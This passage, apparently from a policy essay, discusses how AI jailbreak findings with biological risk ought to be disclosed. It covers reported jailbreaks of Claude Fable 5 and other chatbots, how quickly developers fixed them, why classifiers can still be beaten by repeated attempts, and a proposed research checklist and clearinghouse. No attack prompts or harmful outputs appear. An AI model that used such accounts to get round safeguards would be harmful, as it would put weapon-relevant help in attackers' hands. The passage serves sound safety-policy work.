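Nearly all the disclosure rules in the table assume that somebody can repair the flaw if the finder gives them time. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) questioned whether AI researchers should borrow that assumption from computer security. They were writing about publishing AI research in general, but their argument applies well to jailbreaks.

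They start from the point that publication helps attackers and defenders at once, so what matters is which side gains more. That depends on several things:

- whether attackers would have discovered the same thing anyway;
- how well each side can understand and use the finding;
- how many more people would start working on a defense once they knew about it;
- whether an adequate defense is possible;
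- how easily the defense would reach everyone who needs it.

Shevlane and Dafoe accept that disclosing software flaws often helps defenders, because attackers may well find the bug themselves, the vendor can usually correct the code, and an update can reach millions of machines. They object that people arguing about AI had adopted this conclusion without checking whether the reasons still held. They want the field to learn from other sciences with dangerous findings and then write rules for its own problems. They do not conclude that AI researchers should keep everything secret.

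In the hypothetical study, those questions have different answers for the jailbreak method and for its output. The four companies with hosted models can change their safeguards for every user at once, so a defense against the method is possible and would spread quickly. The fifth developer can improve its next open-weight model but cannot update the copies already in use. No AI developer can do anything about the 12 answers once they leak. Protection would have to come from vaccines, disease surveillance or the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, and none of these improves in 90 days.

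The question about independent discovery is harder. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple, publicly available techniques. If jailbreaks are that common, hiding one protects the public less than it seems to, and fixing one also achieves less, because an attacker can find another. This somewhat weakens both the argument for publishing the method and the argument for treating it like an ordinary bug.

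Attackers also differ in what they can do with a finding. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to get help with explosives. Such a group could use a working prompt immediately, but it would gain much less from learning that a model's safeguards fail on 3% of attempts.

### How quickly developers fix jailbreaks

When Shevlane and Dafoe wrote, there was little evidence on whether developers could fix a jailbreak. There is more now, and it is mixed.

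Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the AI industry to adopt the disclosure practices of computer security, because they think companies can usually fix a problem once they learn of it. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests unreleased models for developers, so he has unusual experience of how companies respond, and also an interest in more outside testing. He and Barton-Cooper say Google considers disclosure programs the wrong solution for jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They answer that some defenses can block a whole class of jailbreaks when given a few examples.

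The best-documented fix concerns hacking rather than biology. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government put export controls on the model because Amazon researchers had found a way around its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone, and by June 30 it had a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

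Eighteen days is fast, but Anthropic had unusual reasons to hurry. Its most capable public model was offline, and the company was in what *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called a standoff with the administration. A university team's email would not create the same urgency. The finding was also fairly minor, since in Anthropic's tests several weaker models could find the same software flaws and every model it tried could write the one demonstration attack.

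The new classifier only made the technique much less likely to work, whereas an ordinary software patch usually removes the bug. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says that whatever still gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker, and repeated attempts might alert its monitoring. But the company also thinks it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

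The fix made the classifier block more harmless requests during routine coding. Willison (2026), a blog post written during the suspension, quotes an argument that the prompts had worked because they were defensive requests, and that the ability behind them could not be removed "without making the model worse at fixing bugs". Biology has a similar problem, since people who make vaccines need to ask about dangerous viruses.

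Two other cases suggest that developers of hosted models can fix biological safeguards quickly or make deeper repairs. OpenAI corrected the weak biological safeguard that SecureBio reported on October 30, 2026, before releasing the model on November 17. In an earlier case, CyberScoop reported that government testers found a universal jailbreak so serious that Anthropic rebuilt its whole system of safeguards instead of patching it. Safeguards have also improved from one model to the next. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two models released six months apart and found that, for certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the later one.

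Cases in which an outsider reported a jailbreak to several companies are less encouraging. On March 6, 2025, the CERT Coordination Center, a body at Carnegie Mellon University that helps vendors handle shared software flaws, told most of the leading AI companies about two jailbreaks that worked on nearly all the leading chatbots. It told X on April 8 and published on April 25, so most companies had 50 days' notice and X had 17. CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) says that various vendors provided statements and altered their services. But only DeepSeek, of the seven vendors listed, has a statement on the page, and the page doesn't show which of the others fixed anything, or when.

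A researcher who reported one of the two jailbreaks, called Inception, to Anthropic says that the company marked it "resolved", but that the same prompts worked again when he tried them a few days before the company's stock market listing. This account comes from iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news item relaying an article in *IEEE Spectrum*, so it is a single researcher's complaint at second hand. If he is right, a jailbreak fix can fail later, and the person who reported the problem finds out only by testing again. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI's address for such problems, with redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

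Fixes for ordinary software are often slow too. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI's effect on the search for software flaws, examined 1,417 reports handled by the Zero Day Initiative, which passes flaws to vendors and gives them 120 days to fix them. Among flaws that vendors did fix, the median time to a fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Google's Chrome browser was quicker, with a median of 36 to 45 days in 2026.

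A motivated company can block a reported technique on a hosted model faster than many vendors fix a bug, so speed is not the main reason to doubt that software rules suit jailbreaks. Shevlane and Dafoe's warning still holds for the open-weight model and the 12 answers. It holds less strongly for hosted models, where a fix makes a method less likely to work but may not last.

### A candidate checklist

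The checklist below combines the tests and practices already described. No law or company policy contains it, and meeting every condition would give a researcher no legal protection.

| Condition | Where it comes from | Cost | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| State a narrow purpose beforehand | Registration in the 2024 safe harbor proposal; written risk plans in US biology policy | Delay, and less freedom to follow up surprises | An attacker can write a plausible plan too |
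| Try stand-in tasks first | Research practice, such as the mathematics tests of jailbroken models; no legal test requires it | An extra experiment | A filter built to catch pathogens may ignore a harmless substitute |
| Collect the least output needed | Proportionality rules in Belgium and Portugal; IBM's duty to stop | Less precise failure rates | A company can dismiss a few bad answers as flukes |
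| Store output securely, then delete it | Belgian and Portuguese deletion rules | Equipment, and lost evidence | Nobody can check the experts' judgment afterwards |
| Name the recipients | Notice rules in Belgium and Portugal; restricted sharing of MLCommons' jailbreaks | Time spent finding the right contacts | People running open-weight copies need the warning but are not on the list |
| Time the release | Coordinated disclosure; the EU code's limit of 30 business days | Users stay uninformed in the meantime | No waiting period makes a weapon recipe safe |
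| Let an outsider judge | The federal review body for biology; independent reviewers in the 2024 proposal | Specialists' time, and further delay | The judge becomes a gatekeeper and a target for thieves |

The first condition is useful because someone can compare the plan with what the researcher did, though it would not stop a determined liar. If the university team had written that it would ask about one pathogen on one model and stop after a set number of answers, a reviewer could notice when it went further. This works only if the team leaves a dated copy with somebody else before it starts. Someone who finds a flaw by accident has no plan to show, so the condition should apply only once she decides to investigate.

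The team in the hypothetical study could have removed much of the danger by first testing its method and the model's accuracy on harmless stand-ins. It could then have asked about the real pathogen only to settle any remaining questions.

How many answers the team needed depends on the study's purpose. With 100 answers instead of 400, and the same 3% rate, the team would have had three useful answers instead of 12, and the plausible range for the true rate would have widened to between about 1% and 8.5%. That is a real loss when comparing two models with similar failure rates, but it matters much less when trying to get a company to repair its safeguards, since the company should presumably act even if the rate is 1%.

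Deletion is harder to accept because science depends on keeping evidence. As a compromise, a qualified outsider could read the useful answers and record a judgment before the team destroys them.

### Recipients and dates for each part

The conditions on recipients and timing work only if the team treats the method, the output and the fact of the failure separately. The developers need the method. The outside judge, and perhaps nobody else, needs to see some of the output. The public should eventually learn that the safeguards failed, how often, and whether the companies fixed them.

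The team then has to decide separately when, if ever, to publish each part. It could publish the failure rate once the companies have had time to respond, even if they haven't responded. It could describe the method in general terms once the fix had passed new tests. The open-weight model may never have a fix that passes, so the team would have to consider whether attackers already know the technique. It should not publish the 12 answers.

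Maple and colleagues treat any release of benchmark material or results as irreversible and judge it by the worst realistic harm that could follow. Irreversibility is a good reason for caution, since researchers can publish withheld material later but cannot take it back once it is out. Used alone, though, their rule would justify endless secrecy, because almost any finding could realistically cause some harm. That risk is smaller if researchers set a fixed date for announcing the failure itself.

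Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a similar division for bounty agreements. Researchers would still have to keep harmful outputs and full prompts confidential, but they could describe their work at a high level after a fix or a reasonable period. They could also tell governments and other affected companies. Anthropic already accepts some of this in its program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which requires no nondisclosure agreement, permits publication once the researcher and the company have coordinated the timing, and lets researchers warn other vendors. As of August 2026, it had no equivalent for biology. Even if a biological method is more dangerous to reveal, as a company might argue, that would not explain why a participant can't say that a jailbreak existed and has been fixed.

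Recipients also need to know whether the team has published its findings or is about to. Organizations that handle reports told Longpre and colleagues that they need this information urgently, yet only two of the 12 reporting systems included the question.

### Who the outside judge could be

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to receive jailbreaks, grade them, notify every affected company and relevant government body at once, and coordinate publication after a limited wait. It would also publish how long each developer took to fix its models, providing proper figures where there are now only scattered cases. They base the proposal on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done this for software since 1988. FLARE-AI can already send reports into the center's process.

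Such a clearinghouse would be less inclined than a developer to play down a finding. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a company that boasts of its safeguards is embarrassed when it confirms a universal jailbreak, and that a written record might later help people who sue it. But the clearinghouse would also gather the most dangerous unfixed jailbreaks in one place. It could reduce that risk by deleting methods after the companies confirm receipt and by never collecting complete outputs from several studies together.

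It would need a standard for grading as well. Anthropic and several partners have proposed one for hacking, with four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes someone beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks it works for, how little effort an attack would need, and how easily others could obtain the technique. The university team's jailbreak would get a mixed score. The 12 useful answers might take an attacker well beyond existing tools, but a 3% success rate and the need for experts to recognize good answers would make it laborious to use. The criteria leave out whether anyone can fix the flaw, which is a serious omission when deciding what to publish, because the jailbreak would score the same on a hosted model as on an open-weight one.

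The judge would also have to know biology. The CERT Coordination Center described its two 2025 jailbreaks as "of low severity on their own", though it noted that they could produce instructions on weapons. That rating may have been right given the information those chatbots could provide at the time. In the hypothetical study, the judge has to decide whether 12 answers about a pathogen would help an attacker, and experience with software flaws does little to prepare someone for that.
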